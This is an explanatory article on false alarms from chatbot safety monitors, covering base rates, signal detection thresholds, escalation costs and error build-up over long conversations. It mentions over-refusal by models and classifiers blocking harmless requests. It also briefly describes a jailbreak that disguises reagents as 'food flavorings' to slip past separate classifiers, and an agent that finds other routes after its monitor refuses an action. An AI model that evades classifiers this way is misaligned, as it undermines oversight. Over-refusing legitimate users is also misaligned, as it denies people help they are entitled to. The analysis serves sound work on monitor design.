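# The cost of false alarms from safety monitors in long AI conversations

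## What conversation safety monitors do and how their mistakes are counted

A conversation safety monitor is an automated system that runs alongside an AI chatbot and scores what the user and the chatbot write for signs of danger. When the score passes a set level, the monitor triggers an action, which can range from a notice on the screen to a message to someone the user knows. Chatbot companies use monitors to look for different dangers, such as requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks and signs that a user may be thinking of suicide.

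The monitor is separate from the language model that writes the replies. That model is also trained to refuse some requests, but the training fails in known ways. Certain wordings, known as jailbreaks, get a model to answer questions it would normally decline. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested a pair of trained monitors against automated jailbreaks, and the share that succeeded fell from 86% to below 5%. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, has acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may also degrade as a conversation gets longer.

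Monitors also raise alarms on harmless conversations. Each false alarm burdens someone, and who it burdens and how much depend on what the alarm triggers. How common false alarms seem depends, more than one might expect, on what one counts.

### One message through the monitor

A nursing student who has been revising for a toxicology exam for a dozen turns (a turn is one user message and the model's reply) might ask how a certain poison stops the heart. The monitor's response depends first on how much of the conversation it reads.

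The 2025 design had two classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. One read the user's message, and the other read the model's reply as it came out. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers learned to write exchanges that looked harmless to each classifier separately. For example, if a user gets the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", the reply on its own seems to be about cooking. The paper's replacement design scores the reply together with the conversation that led to it. According to Anthropic's support page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, its current checks extend further, to everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can set off an alarm. OpenAI has also given the chatbot itself more context. *Helping ChatGPT better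 recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a separate model that writes short notes on earlier conversations, which ChatGPT uses in rare high-risk cases. More context could make a false alarm less likely for the student, because the exam explains the question, or more likely, because a dozen turns about poisons give the classifier more text on that subject to score.

Cunningham and colleagues compute the score in two stages. The first is a probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the model produces internally as it writes. Because those numbers already exist, the probe needs almost no extra computing. It gives a new score at every token (a word or part of a word), and the system averages over recent tokens so that one odd word cannot raise an alarm alone. If the average passes a first threshold, a second classifier, which needs more computing, also scores the exchange.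 The system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 and refuses if the result passes a second threshold. In a month-long trial on live traffic starting in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. So about 109 in every 110 first-stage alarms did not lead to a flag, and their only effect was some extra computing.

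*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form of a monitor. The monitor produces a series of scores s₁, s₂, … as the text unfolds, and raises an alarm at the first step k at which the score crosses a threshold λ. The paper's score measures safety, so the alarm goes off when the score falls below λ. If the score measured danger, the alarm would go off when it rose above λ. A step may be a token, a stage in a chain of reasoning or a whole reply. Later safe scores don't cancel the alarm. The right λ depends on how common danger is and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

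### What an alarm sets off

From roughly the mildest to the most severe, a provider can respond to an alarm in these ways:

1. Log the message. The user notices nothing and loses a little privacy. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, does not even count this as a flag. The service has to recommend that somebody act.
2. Warn the user. A person who did not need the warning, or the crisis-line number, loses a few seconds and may take offence.
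3. Refuse. The user goes without an answer, and sometimes pays for the refusal. Anthropic charges for certain refusals that arrive before any output, in the categories where it measures the fewest false alarms.
4. Fall back, which means handing the request to a less capable model. The user gets an answer, probably a weaker one, and in Claude's apps the conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back by hand.
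5. Pause the chat. A Claude user who has turned automatic switching off must edit the message or send it to a weaker model before going on.
6. Send the conversation to a human reviewer. A stranger reads something private, and the reviewer spends time on it that a real case may have needed. Both costs grow with the number of false alarms. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for automated moderators, warns that over-flagging "silences users and overwhelms human review."
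7. Notify a relative or friend. The contact gets a fright, and the user may have to explain a conversation that was never meant for them.
8. Call the police. A mistake here can put officers at the door of someone who needed no help, or who is in distress and now has a second problem.

The seventh step already exists. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user nominate another adult as a contact. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this contact. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, aiming to finish within an hour. The contact gets a brief message only if the reviewers share the concern, and the message gives the general reason but no transcript. OpenAI acknowledges that a notification "may not always reflect exactly what someone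 is experiencing." The reviewers presumably keep many of the monitor's mistakes from reaching the contact, though OpenAI gives no count. But by the time a reviewer dismisses a false alarm, the user has already been told that ChatGPT may notify someone, and a stranger has read the conversation.

A missed case usually harms someone other than the user. If a monitor fails to stop a request for help with a weapon, the victims are people who never used the chatbot, though with self-harm the victim is the user. A provider that sets one threshold for everybody is therefore trading the harm false alarms do to users against the harm missed cases do, mostly to other people. Both kinds of mistake also hurt the provider, because false alarms drive away customers and missed cases damage its reputation.

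### Four outcomes and a table

A monitor either raises an alarm or doesn't, and each case is either harmful or harmless, so there are four possible outcomes. The table gives invented counts for 100,000 conversations, 100 of which are harmful.

| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 hits | 10 misses | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 false alarms | 98,901 correct silences | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

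The base rate, meaning how common harmful cases are, is 0.1%. The hit rate is 90 out of 100, or 90%, and the false alarm rate is 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is only 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%, even though the hit rate and false alarm rate sound good. A reviewer who opens these alarms will find about eleven harmless conversations for each harmful one.

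The monitor in this example is working properly, but harmless conversations are so common that 1% of them far outnumber 90% of the harmful ones. OpenAI makes the same point about its own measurements in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which compares them to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a highly accurate test for such a disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

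Precision therefore depends on the traffic as well as the monitor. The same monitor has 99% precision on a test set in which half the conversations are harmful, but 48% when only 1% are. Many test sets are balanced in this way because, as *Safety-Flag* explains, a moderator that flags everything would get a perfect score on a set with only harmful items. Precision measured on a balanced set is misleading, though, and *SITO* recalculates it for traffic that is 1%, 5% and 10% harmful.

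The false alarm rate is the share of harmless conversations that trigger an alarm, and it is easily confused with the share of alarms that are false. In the table above, 1% of harmless conversations trigger an alarm, but 92% of alarms are false. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) looked at monitors for AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with outside tools. Between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms fell on safe runs. The paper calls this a high false-positive rate, but the figure is the share of alarms that are false (one minus precision) and does not measure how likely a safe run is to trigger an alarm.

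### Per turn, per conversation, per user, per week

A false alarm rate is a fraction, and papers and companies put different things in the denominator. Suppose 1,000 people each hold two harmless conversations of ten turns in a week, and the monitor raises 20 false alarms. The per-turn false alarm rate is 0.1%, because there were 20,000 turns. If each alarm landed in a different conversation and on a different person, the rate per conversation is 1% and the weekly rate per user is 2%. Over a longer period, the share of users with at least one false alarm can only go up.

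The rate per turn can't be converted directly into the rate per conversation, because alarms may bunch together. If the same 20 alarms fell in four conversations, five in each, the rate per turn would still be 0.1%, but the rate per conversation would drop to 0.2%. Bunching is likely in practice. According to Anthropic's support page, the safeguards may trigger again if users switch back to the stronger model after a fallback while the original request is still part of the conversation.

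The number of alarms can also differ from the number of turns affected. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, notes that a single turn can produce several refusals when an agent and its helper agents each send requests. After a fallback, the interface can send later turns of the same conversation directly to the weaker model for about an hour. Those turns raise no alarm, so a tally of alarms leaves them out.

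A reported rate depends heavily on the unit counted. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users active in a week and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures estimate how common the signs are, not how often a monitor raises false alarms, but two accurate reports of one monitor's false alarms could differ by the same factor of seven. Researchers mostly count whole conversations. Schirmer and colleagues define the false alarm rate as the share of safe sequences with at least one alarm. *SpecGuard* (2026), which compares monitors on 10,075 dialogues averaging just under five turns, treats a dialogue as flagged if a turn-by-turn classifier flags any turn. Under that rule, a classifier has more chances to wrongly flag a longer dialogue.

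Comparing rates measured in different units can also make an improvement look larger than it is. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a public summary of the work by Cunningham and colleagues, reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% is the increase in refusals over a sample of 5,000 conversations, while the 0.05% is a share of single queries. Cunningham and colleagues also report a rate of 0.073% of live queries for a previous-generation system, and compared with that, the drop is about a third.

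### Why a flag rate is only a ceiling

A provider can easily measure its flag rate, the share of all traffic that sets off an alarm, rightly or wrongly. Counting the false alarms is harder because live traffic is not labeled as harmful or harmless, so somebody has to read the flagged conversations and judge them. Sorting alarms by score helps little, since the audit of agent monitors found that true and false alarms often had similar scores.

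Write b for the base rate, H for the hit rate and A for the false alarm rate. The flag rate is then

F = bH + (1 − b)A.

The second term is the share of all traffic that the monitor flags wrongly. It cannot be larger than F, because the first term cannot be negative. (A, which divides by harmless traffic only, also stays at or below F, provided the monitor flags harmful cases at least as often as harmless ones.) The gap between F and the wrongly flagged share depends on b. In the table, alarms far outnumber harmful conversations, so the flag rate of 1.089% is a fair estimate of the wrongly flagged share, which is 0.999%. A flag rate of 0.05% may be a poor estimate, because one harmful query in 2,000 would be enough to account for every alarm.

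Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% figure for Anthropic's monitor as the proportion of queries refused, so the share of queries wrongly flagged could be anywhere from zero to 0.05%. Anthropic's public summary describes the same number as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which the paper's definition does not support.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) warns that the supposedly negative part of one dataset contains many direct attacks, so alarms on it should not be counted as false alarms on ordinary chat. The paper measures false alarms on ordinary chat separately, using about 1,000 real multi-turn conversations that it first filtered for known unsafe keywords.

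### Was it the monitor or the model?

If the nursing student's harmless request is refused, the monitor may have raised an alarm, or the model may have declined by itself. Both are over-refusal and equally annoying to the student, but they need different remedies. Changing the monitor's threshold won't fix a model that training has made too cautious.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), an audit of moderation across AI providers, sorts refusals into three kinds: error messages, fixed texts that replace the model's reply, and refusals the model generates, which vary in wording and may not recur when the question is repeated. The audit assumes that the first two kinds come from a monitor outside the model and the third from the model's training. This is reasonable, but it is a guess made without access to the providers' systems. *RefusalBench* (2026), which put biology questions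 to many models, had to guess similarly. Of 2,223 refusals by Anthropic's models, 2,218 cited safety policy in a small number of standard wordings, which the paper takes as consistent with a filter.

Developers who use Anthropic's interface can now tell when a classifier has refused a request, because the refusal carries a machine-readable mark and usually names the policy area. Claude's apps show a notice when the model switches. Users did not always get this information. Anthropic changed course in June 2026 after a backlash over silent downgrades (Fortune, 2026).

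When researchers can separate a monitor's blocks from the model's own refusals, the blocks make up a large share of the total for some models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from public test sets to Claude Opus 5. The provider's classifier stopped 794 of them, and the model wrote 790 refusals. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, the classifier blocked 17.4% and the model refused 6.2%. A study that counted only the model's written refusals would have missed most of the over-refusal on that set. None of the other models that Jordan screened had a substantial rate of blocks, so the split is weak evidence about chatbots in general.

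Counting a filter's blocks as wrong answers can make a capable model look weak. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) gave 25 models 600 logic puzzles hidden in old letters and receipts. A content filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of them. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 for recovering the facts in the 14 puzzles it answered, but only 0.023 over all 600. Eisner reports such blocks as missing data. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of AI agents on biosecurity tasks, reports the model's refusals and the provider's blocks as separate shares of the same total attempts, so readers can add them or look at either alone.

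## How signal detection theory sets an alarm threshold

A provider that lowers its monitor's threshold catches more harmful conversations but also raises more false alarms. Signal detection theory describes this tradeoff and gives a formula for the threshold that does the least harm on average. Engineers developed the theory in the 1950s to pick electronic signals out of noise. Green and Swets's 1966 textbook applied it to the study of perception, and Macmillan and Creelman wrote a user's guide in 1991. Radiologists and weather forecasters also use it, and researchers now apply it to language models. For example, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) studies when a model should act, and counts acting when it shouldn't as a false alarm.

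### Two overlapping distributions

The theory assumes that the evidence in each case can be expressed as one number. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with made-up figures for eye pressure. Healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40, and eyes with glaucoma have pressures from 10 to 50. A reading between 10 and 40 could come from either kind of eye, so any cut-off in that range will misclassify some eyes.

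A monitor's danger score is the same sort of number. Harmless conversations mostly score low and harmful ones mostly score high, but their scores overlap. The nursing student's question about poisons probably falls in the overlap.

In the standard version of the theory, both groups of scores follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with the same standard deviation. The sensitivity index, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. If we measure scores from the harmless average, harmless scores center on 0 and harmful scores center on d′. For a threshold λ, the false alarm rate A and the hit rate H are the shares of each distribution that lie above it:

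A = 1 − Φ(λ)

H = 1 − Φ(λ − d′)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Writing z for the inverse of Φ, it follows that

d′ = z(H) − z(A).

One hit rate and one false alarm rate are enough to estimate d′. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives an example with 47 hits in 60 trials with a signal and 21 false alarms in 60 trials without one, which makes d′ about 1.17. A monitor with a 90% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate has a d′ of about 3.6.

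A test with no false alarms would make d′ infinite, so researchers usually add half a case to each cell of the table. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) makes this correction when it applies the theory to chatbot refusals, counting a refused unsafe request as a hit and a refused safe one as a false alarm. It finds that a system prompt, which is a developer's standing instructions to a model, mostly moves the model's threshold for refusing. The prompt leaves d′, which measures how well the model tells unsafe requests from safe ones, roughly unchanged.

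### The curve of hits against false alarms

If d′ stays fixed and the threshold moves, the hit rate and the false alarm rate rise and fall together. Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A very strict threshold sits at the lower left of the curve, where there are almost no alarms, and a very lenient one sits at the upper right, where nearly everything sets off an alarm.

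For a monitor with d′ = 3, a threshold of 2.33 gives a false alarm rate of 1% and a hit rate of about 75%. Raising the threshold to 3.29 removes 19 out of every 20 false alarms, cutting the rate to 0.05%, but it also loses almost half the hits, lowering the hit rate to about 39%.

A d′ of 3 is good, because it means a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 98% of the time. This probability is the area under the ROC curve. Swets and colleagues report an area of 97% for the two best of the three HIV screening tests they compare.

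The slope of the curve at any threshold equals the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a score at that threshold is in a harmful case than in a harmless one. In the glaucoma example, a pressure of 30 is about twice as common among diseased eyes as among healthy ones, so the likelihood ratio is about 2. At a pressure of 20, it is one half.

### Deriving the best threshold

Suppose a false alarm costs f, a miss costs m, and correct decisions cost nothing. A case has come in, and given its score, the probability that it is harmful is p. Raising an alarm costs (1 − p)f on average, because the alarm is a mistake only if the case is harmless. Staying silent costs pm on average. The alarm is the cheaper choice when pm is greater than (1 − p)f, which rearranges to

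p > f / (f + m).

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should raise an alarm whenever the probability of harm is above 1 in 1,001.

Swets and colleagues use an example from mammography to show how much the cut-off matters. If doctors order more tests whenever the chance of cancer is above 5%, they find 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. If they lower the cut-off to 2%, they find 95 of every 100 cancers and alarm 50 of every 100 healthy women. By the formula, 5% is the right cut-off if missing a cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless follow-up, and 2% if it is 49 times as bad.

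This rule needs a trustworthy probability, and many monitors only produce a score. Bayes' rule connects the two. With b for the base rate and L for the likelihood ratio of the score,

p / (1 − p) = [b / (1 − b)] × L.

Substituting this into the first rule gives the same rule in terms of the likelihood ratio. Raise an alarm when

L > [(1 − b) / b] × (f / m).

Swets and colleagues credit the formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), who also counted the benefits of correct decisions. Counting them adds the benefit of a correct silence to f and the benefit of a correct alarm to m.

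The first factor on the right is large when harm is rare, which calls for a strict threshold. The second is small when misses do great harm, which calls for a lenient one. Landy gives the example of airport baggage screening, where bombs are extremely rare and missing one is a disaster. In experiments, people usually move their threshold in the right direction when the odds or payoffs change, but not far enough.

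Inspectors with no agreed threshold can have very different false alarm rates. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and had technicians look for cracks. Among the 121 who used ultrasound, false alarm rates ranged from 0 to nearly 1.

For normal distributions with equal spread, the likelihood-ratio rule becomes a single cut-off on the score. Writing β for the right-hand side of the rule, the best threshold is

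λ = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′.

### One harmful case in 10,000

Take a monitor with d′ = 3, traffic in which one case in 10,000 is harmful, and a miss that costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm. Then β = 9,999 × 1/1,000, or almost exactly 10. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.30, so

λ = 1.5 + 2.30/3 ≈ 2.27.

About 1.2% of harmless scores and 77% of harmful scores lie above that threshold. In a million cases, 100 are harmful, and the monitor catches 77 of them. It also raises about 11,700 false alarms among the 999,900 harmless cases, so only about one alarm in 150 is correct.

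The table compares this threshold with a stricter one and with better monitors. The last column is the total cost per million cases, counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 1,000. Without a monitor, the total would be 100,000.

| Monitor and threshold | False alarm rate | Hit rate | Correct alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 3, best threshold | 1.17% | 77% | 1 in 153 | 34,900 |
| d′ = 3, stricter threshold | 0.05% | 39% | 1 in 14 | 61,900 |
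| d′ = 4, best threshold | 0.50% | 92% | 1 in 55 | 12,700 |
| d′ = 5, best threshold | 0.15% | 98% | 1 in 17 | 3,600 |

If one miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the best threshold produces 152 false alarms for every correct one. The monitor would look broken to the people who answer its alarms, but 152 false alarms are still much less bad than the miss they prevent. At this threshold, the least convincing alarm has only a 1 in 1,001 chance of being right. Most alarms are somewhat more convincing, and on average about 1 in 150 is right.

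The stricter threshold in the second row looks much better to them because one alarm in 14 is correct. It avoids about 11,200 false alarms but misses 38 more harmful cases. At these costs, the additional misses outweigh the avoided false alarms.

Some organizations decide on the highest false alarm rate they can tolerate and then get as many hits as they can within that limit. Swets and colleagues list this as a legitimate goal, and it lets organizations set a threshold without stating how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. But the limit they choose still implies a ratio. For the monitor in this example, a limit of 0.05% is the best choice only if a miss is about 46 times as bad as a false alarm. For someone who considers a miss 1,000 times as bad, that limit is too low.

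### The base-rate argument and the better detector

Computer security researchers ran into this problem decades ago. An intrusion detector searches the activity on a computer network for signs of a break-in, and nearly all of it is innocent. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) begins with the example of a disease as rare as the one in OpenAI's comparison. Even if a test for the disease is right 99% of the time, somebody who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick. Most people guess much higher, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

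Axelsson then imagines a small office network that produces 100,000 events a day, two of them from intrusions. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, its false alarm rate must fall to about 1 in 100,000 before two-thirds of its alarms are correct. With a more realistic hit rate of 70%, 58% of alarms are correct at that false alarm rate. A false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms are correct. Axelsson concludes that a detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognize intrusions.

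Swets and colleagues report an even more extreme case. The US Federal Aviation Administration considered a luggage scanner that would detect 95% of plastic explosives and wrongly flag 5% of harmless bags. By one estimate, it would have produced 5 million false alarms for each real bomb.

It is tempting to conclude that the cure is a stricter threshold. That does raise precision, and one can see how from a version of Bayes' rule for alarms:

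correct alarms / false alarms = [b / (1 − b)] × (H / A).

The provider has little control over the base rate b, so precision depends on the ratio of the hit rate to the false alarm rate. A stricter threshold lowers both, but in the standard model it lowers the false alarm rate faster, so precision rises while more true cases are missed. If an intrusion detector with d′ = 3 is set to Axelsson's false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, it catches only about 10% of intrusions. Its precision is still only about 17%, because it has so few hits relative to false alarms. Reaching a 70% hit rate at that false alarm rate requires a d′ of about 4.8.

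A better detector can raise precision without lowering the hit rate. If the monitor in the 1-in-10,000 example improved from d′ = 3 to d′ = 4 and the provider kept the hit rate at 77%, the false alarm rate would fall from 1.2% to about 0.05%, and one alarm in eight would be correct. Under the cost formula, however, much of the improvement goes toward catching more harmful cases, and only one alarm in 55 is correct, as the table shows. A provider that follows the formula therefore gains less precision than the better monitor would allow.

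Swets and colleagues describe a study in which general radiologists read mammograms more accurately with the help of a checklist of features and a computed probability of cancer. They read the mammograms first in their usual way and again months later with these aids. At a false alarm rate of 20%, the hit rate rose from 67% to 80%. The radiologists could instead have kept the hit rate at 67% and cut the false alarm rate from 20% to 8%.

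In 2000, it was unclear whether intrusion detectors could improve enough to meet the target false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. Axelsson compared published test results with that target. Some detectors had false alarm rates tens to thousands of times too high, and a few came close to the target, though on limited data. Axelsson also acknowledged that the base rate in the argument was a guess. The calculation gives the accuracy a detector needs but doesn't rule out building one that accurate.

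### How far the assumptions hold

The likelihood-ratio rule holds whatever shape the two distributions have because, as Landy explains, its derivation uses only the ratio of the two probabilities. The formula for λ and all the percentages above also assume that the distributions are normal and have equal spread. If those assumptions were right, an ROC curve drawn on axes scaled in standard deviations would be a straight line with a slope of 1. In *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, Swets (1986) found that real curves are close to straight on such axes but that their slopes vary, which suggests that the two distributions often have different spreads.

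Harmful conversations are a mixed group, so their scores may well vary more than those of harmless ones. If their standard deviation were twice as large and the averages stayed the same, the hit rate would drop from 75% to 63% at 1% false alarms, but rise from 39% to 44% at 0.05%. With unequal spreads, the best rule may need two cut-offs, because very low scores can also be more likely in harmful conversations than in harmless ones.

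Harmless traffic is also mixed, and that may matter more. Suppose one harmless conversation in 100 is about a dangerous subject, like the nursing student's, and that these conversations score two standard deviations higher on average. A threshold meant to give a false alarm rate of 0.05% then gives about 0.15%, and two-thirds of the false alarms come from that 1% of conversations. A provider that calculated its threshold from the middle of the distribution would miss this increase, so it has to measure the false alarm rate on real traffic.

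The costs are harder to measure than the scores. Nobody knows that a miss is worth exactly 1,000 false alarms, and the ratio surely differs between a weapons request and a mildly rude message. Some imprecision is tolerable, because *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (von Winterfeldt and Edwards, 1973) showed that expected value changes little near the best threshold. When both kinds of error cost the same and both kinds of case are equally common, a threshold that is off by a whole standard deviation loses about 10% of the expected value or less. But the paper also found that the loss grows when one kind of case is very rare or the costs are large, and both are true of conversation monitoring.

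In the 1-in-10,000 example, setting the threshold one standard deviation too low would triple the total cost, which is slightly worse than having no monitor. Setting it one standard deviation too high would raise the cost by about 75%. Only a large error in estimating costs would move the threshold that far, so a rough estimate of the cost of a miss is good enough. Overestimating or underestimating it by a factor of two raises the total cost by only 6% to 8%. A tenfold overestimate doubles the total cost, and a tenfold underestimate raises it by half.

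The same goes for the base rate, because the formula depends only on the product of the two ratios. If harm were ten times rarer than in the example, the best false alarm rate would fall from 1.2% to about 0.12%, and the hit rate from 77% to 49%. Base rates can differ much more than that between groups of users. Swets and colleagues describe how the makers of HIV tests chose thresholds for screening donated blood, which then stayed in place when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. The number of infected people per 100,000 ranged from 30 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. With costs held constant, the best threshold, expressed as a likelihood ratio, ranged from about 3,000 to nearly 1. A chatbot provider that uses one threshold for schoolchildren, security researchers and the general public may be making a similar mistake. Attackers can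 also raise the base rate by arriving in large numbers after somebody publishes a new jailbreak.

The derivation also treats each case separately, but in a conversation a suspicious question makes the next one more suspicious, and a long conversation gives a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. Axelsson raises the related question of how much data a detector should examine before one can say that it has missed an intrusion. In the example above, "one case in 10,000" could refer to messages or to conversations, and the best threshold would depend on which.

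Finally, the formula values each hit as if someone always acted on the alarm. If people ignore some alarms or respond late, a hit prevents less harm than that, and the calculated threshold is too low. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the operator's dilemma when most alarms are false. Responding to all of them is expensive, but ignoring them makes the detector useless, so the paper proposes rules under which the operator waits before responding.

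Aviation officials have faced this problem with cockpit warnings. According to Swets and colleagues, the officials asked whether one true alarm in 20 was enough to keep pilots responding quickly, a far higher proportion than the 1 in 150 that results from the formula in the example. In the 1990s the Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to shut down collision-warning devices because the devices were distracting pilots and air traffic controllers. Even so, buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly continued to specify a high hit rate without limiting false alarms.

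## How small per-turn error rates add up over a long conversation

A monitor can make a mistake at every turn, so a false alarm rate that looks negligible for one message can be substantial for a whole conversation. The conversation's overall rate depends on its length and on whether the mistakes are scattered or clustered. Checking every turn can also help the monitor detect someone who does harmful things over many turns.

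### The formula for independent turns

Suppose a harmless conversation has n turns and the per-turn false alarm rate is p. The chance that the monitor stays silent on any one turn is 1 − p. If its mistakes are independent, meaning that a false alarm on one turn makes a false alarm on another neither more nor less likely, the chance that it stays silent on all n turns is (1 − p)^n. The conversation false alarm rate, C, is the chance that it raises at least one alarm:

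C = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The expected number of false alarms is np, whether or not errors on different turns are independent. When np is small, C and np are almost the same, because hardly any conversations get two false alarms. In longer conversations, C levels off just below 100%, while np keeps growing. The table shows C, with np in brackets.

| Per-turn rate | 10 turns | 100 turns | 1,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
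| 0.05% | 0.5% (0.005) | 4.9% (0.05) | 39% (0.5) |
| 0.4% | 3.9% (0.04) | 33% (0.4) | 98% (4) |
| 1% | 9.6% (0.1) | 63% (1) | over 99.9% (10) |

The first rate is the share of live queries that Anthropic's monitor flagged, which is an upper bound on its false alarms. The second is the rate at which a different monitor wrongly blocked single actions by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so for that rate n counts actions. The third is a round number.

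Whether C or np matters more depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm ends the conversation or frightens a relative, C matters more because the first alarm causes most of the harm. If each alarm wastes a little time, np matters more because the total time lost is proportional to it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that 0.4% "sounds small" but would be a serious problem on long tasks if every false alarm ended the session. By the formula, half of all sessions would end by the 173rd action. The monitor instead sends its refusal back to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the job, so false alarms cause about four retries in a session of 1,000 actions.

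Few conversations reach 1,000 turns, but some people have many conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 people whose chats with AI systems showed signs of delusion. Their median conversation had 14 messages, or about seven turns, while the average had about 82 messages because a few ran very long. The logs contain 391,562 messages, or about 196,000 turns. If all of those turns had been harmless, a monitor with a per-turn false alarm rate of 0.05% would have raised about 98 false alarms, or about five per person.

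### Why false alarms cluster

Turns in a real conversation are not independent. A nursing student who asks about one poison at turn 12 will probably ask about another at turn 13, using the same vocabulary, and may return the next day to study the next chapter. A false alarm on one turn suggests that the monitor tends to flag this subject or this person's way of writing, so another false alarm is more likely.

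For a given per-turn rate p, C is highest, at np, when no conversation gets more than one false alarm. It is lowest, at p, when the alarms fall on every turn of a few conversations and nowhere else. With a rate of 0.05% and 100 turns, C must therefore lie between 0.05% and 5%. The formula that assumes independent errors gives 4.9%, so for rates this small it comes close to the worst case.

In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) trained a model to mark which user turns in a conversation are evidence of harm, and ran it on 587 harmless conversations written to be hard to tell from harmful ones. It wrongly marked 731 of the 3,683 turns, or 19.8%. The conversations averaged about 6.3 turns, so if the mistakes were independent, about 75% of conversations would have had at least one. Only 42% did, and those had about three each. The marks were not live alarms, and the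 test was deliberately hard, so the rates are weak evidence of how deployed monitors perform. But the gap between 75% and 42% is what we would expect if mistakes cluster in the same conversations.

The same model also gives a single verdict on each whole conversation, and that verdict was wrong for 20% of the harmless conversations, about half as many. The two outputs have different purposes and thresholds, which may explain part of the difference, but a monitor that judges a conversation once also has only one chance to raise a false alarm.

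Alarms also cluster by user. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran a set of classifiers for emotional content on the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of the classifiers were set off in fewer than 1% of the typical user's conversations, but in more than half of the conversations of a few users in the top tenth. This shows that whatever sets off a classifier tends to recur with the same people, but it doesn't measure how errors cluster, because many of the detections were presumably correct.

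### The same average rate, spread unevenly

Suppose that 1% of harmless conversations are about sensitive subjects and have a false alarm rate of 4% per turn, while the other 99% have a rate of 0.01%. The average is still 0.05%, because 0.01 × 4% + 0.99 × 0.01% ≈ 0.05%. If each conversation has 100 turns, and turns are independent within each group, 100,000 conversations turn out like this:

| | Conversations | With at least one false alarm | False alarms |
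|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1,000 | 983 | 4,000 |
| Ordinary | 99,000 | 985 | 990 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,968 | 4,990 |

About 2% of conversations have at least one false alarm, compared with the 5% that the simple formula predicts. A provider that looked only at this total would miss that the false alarms are concentrated in sensitive conversations. Of these, 98% have at least one, 91% have two or more, and the average is four. Sensitive conversations make up 1% of all conversations but receive 80% of the false alarms.

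The people in that 1% would include nurses who ask about lethal doses because they treat overdoses, novelists who spend a hundred turns on a single poisoning, and security staff who paste in malicious code to analyze it for work. They would lose answers, or get weaker ones, several times in a conversation. People in distress who are in no danger might instead get the same crisis-line message repeatedly, or have strangers read what they wrote. Someone who has one 100-turn conversation a week on ordinary subjects would see a false alarm about once in two years, while someone in the sensitive group who used the system as much would see four a week.

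These rates are invented, and the real split will differ between monitors, but 4% on sensitive material is plausible. In Jordan's test, the provider's classifier blocked 17.4% of a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous.

Improvements can also look better or worse than they are. If the provider halved the per-turn rate in sensitive conversations from 4% to 2%, the total number of false alarms would fall by 40%. Yet 87% of sensitive conversations would still have at least one, and the share of all conversations with an alarm would fall only from 1.97% to 1.85%. If the provider instead removed every false alarm from ordinary conversations, that share would fall by half, but the nurses and novelists would get as many false alarms as before.

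### Monitors that reread the conversation

A monitor that rereads the whole conversation at every turn scores an ambiguous passage again each time, even after the topic changes. It can therefore raise an alarm on a question about lunch because of something the user wrote an hour earlier. A monitor that scores only the latest turn scores the passage just once.

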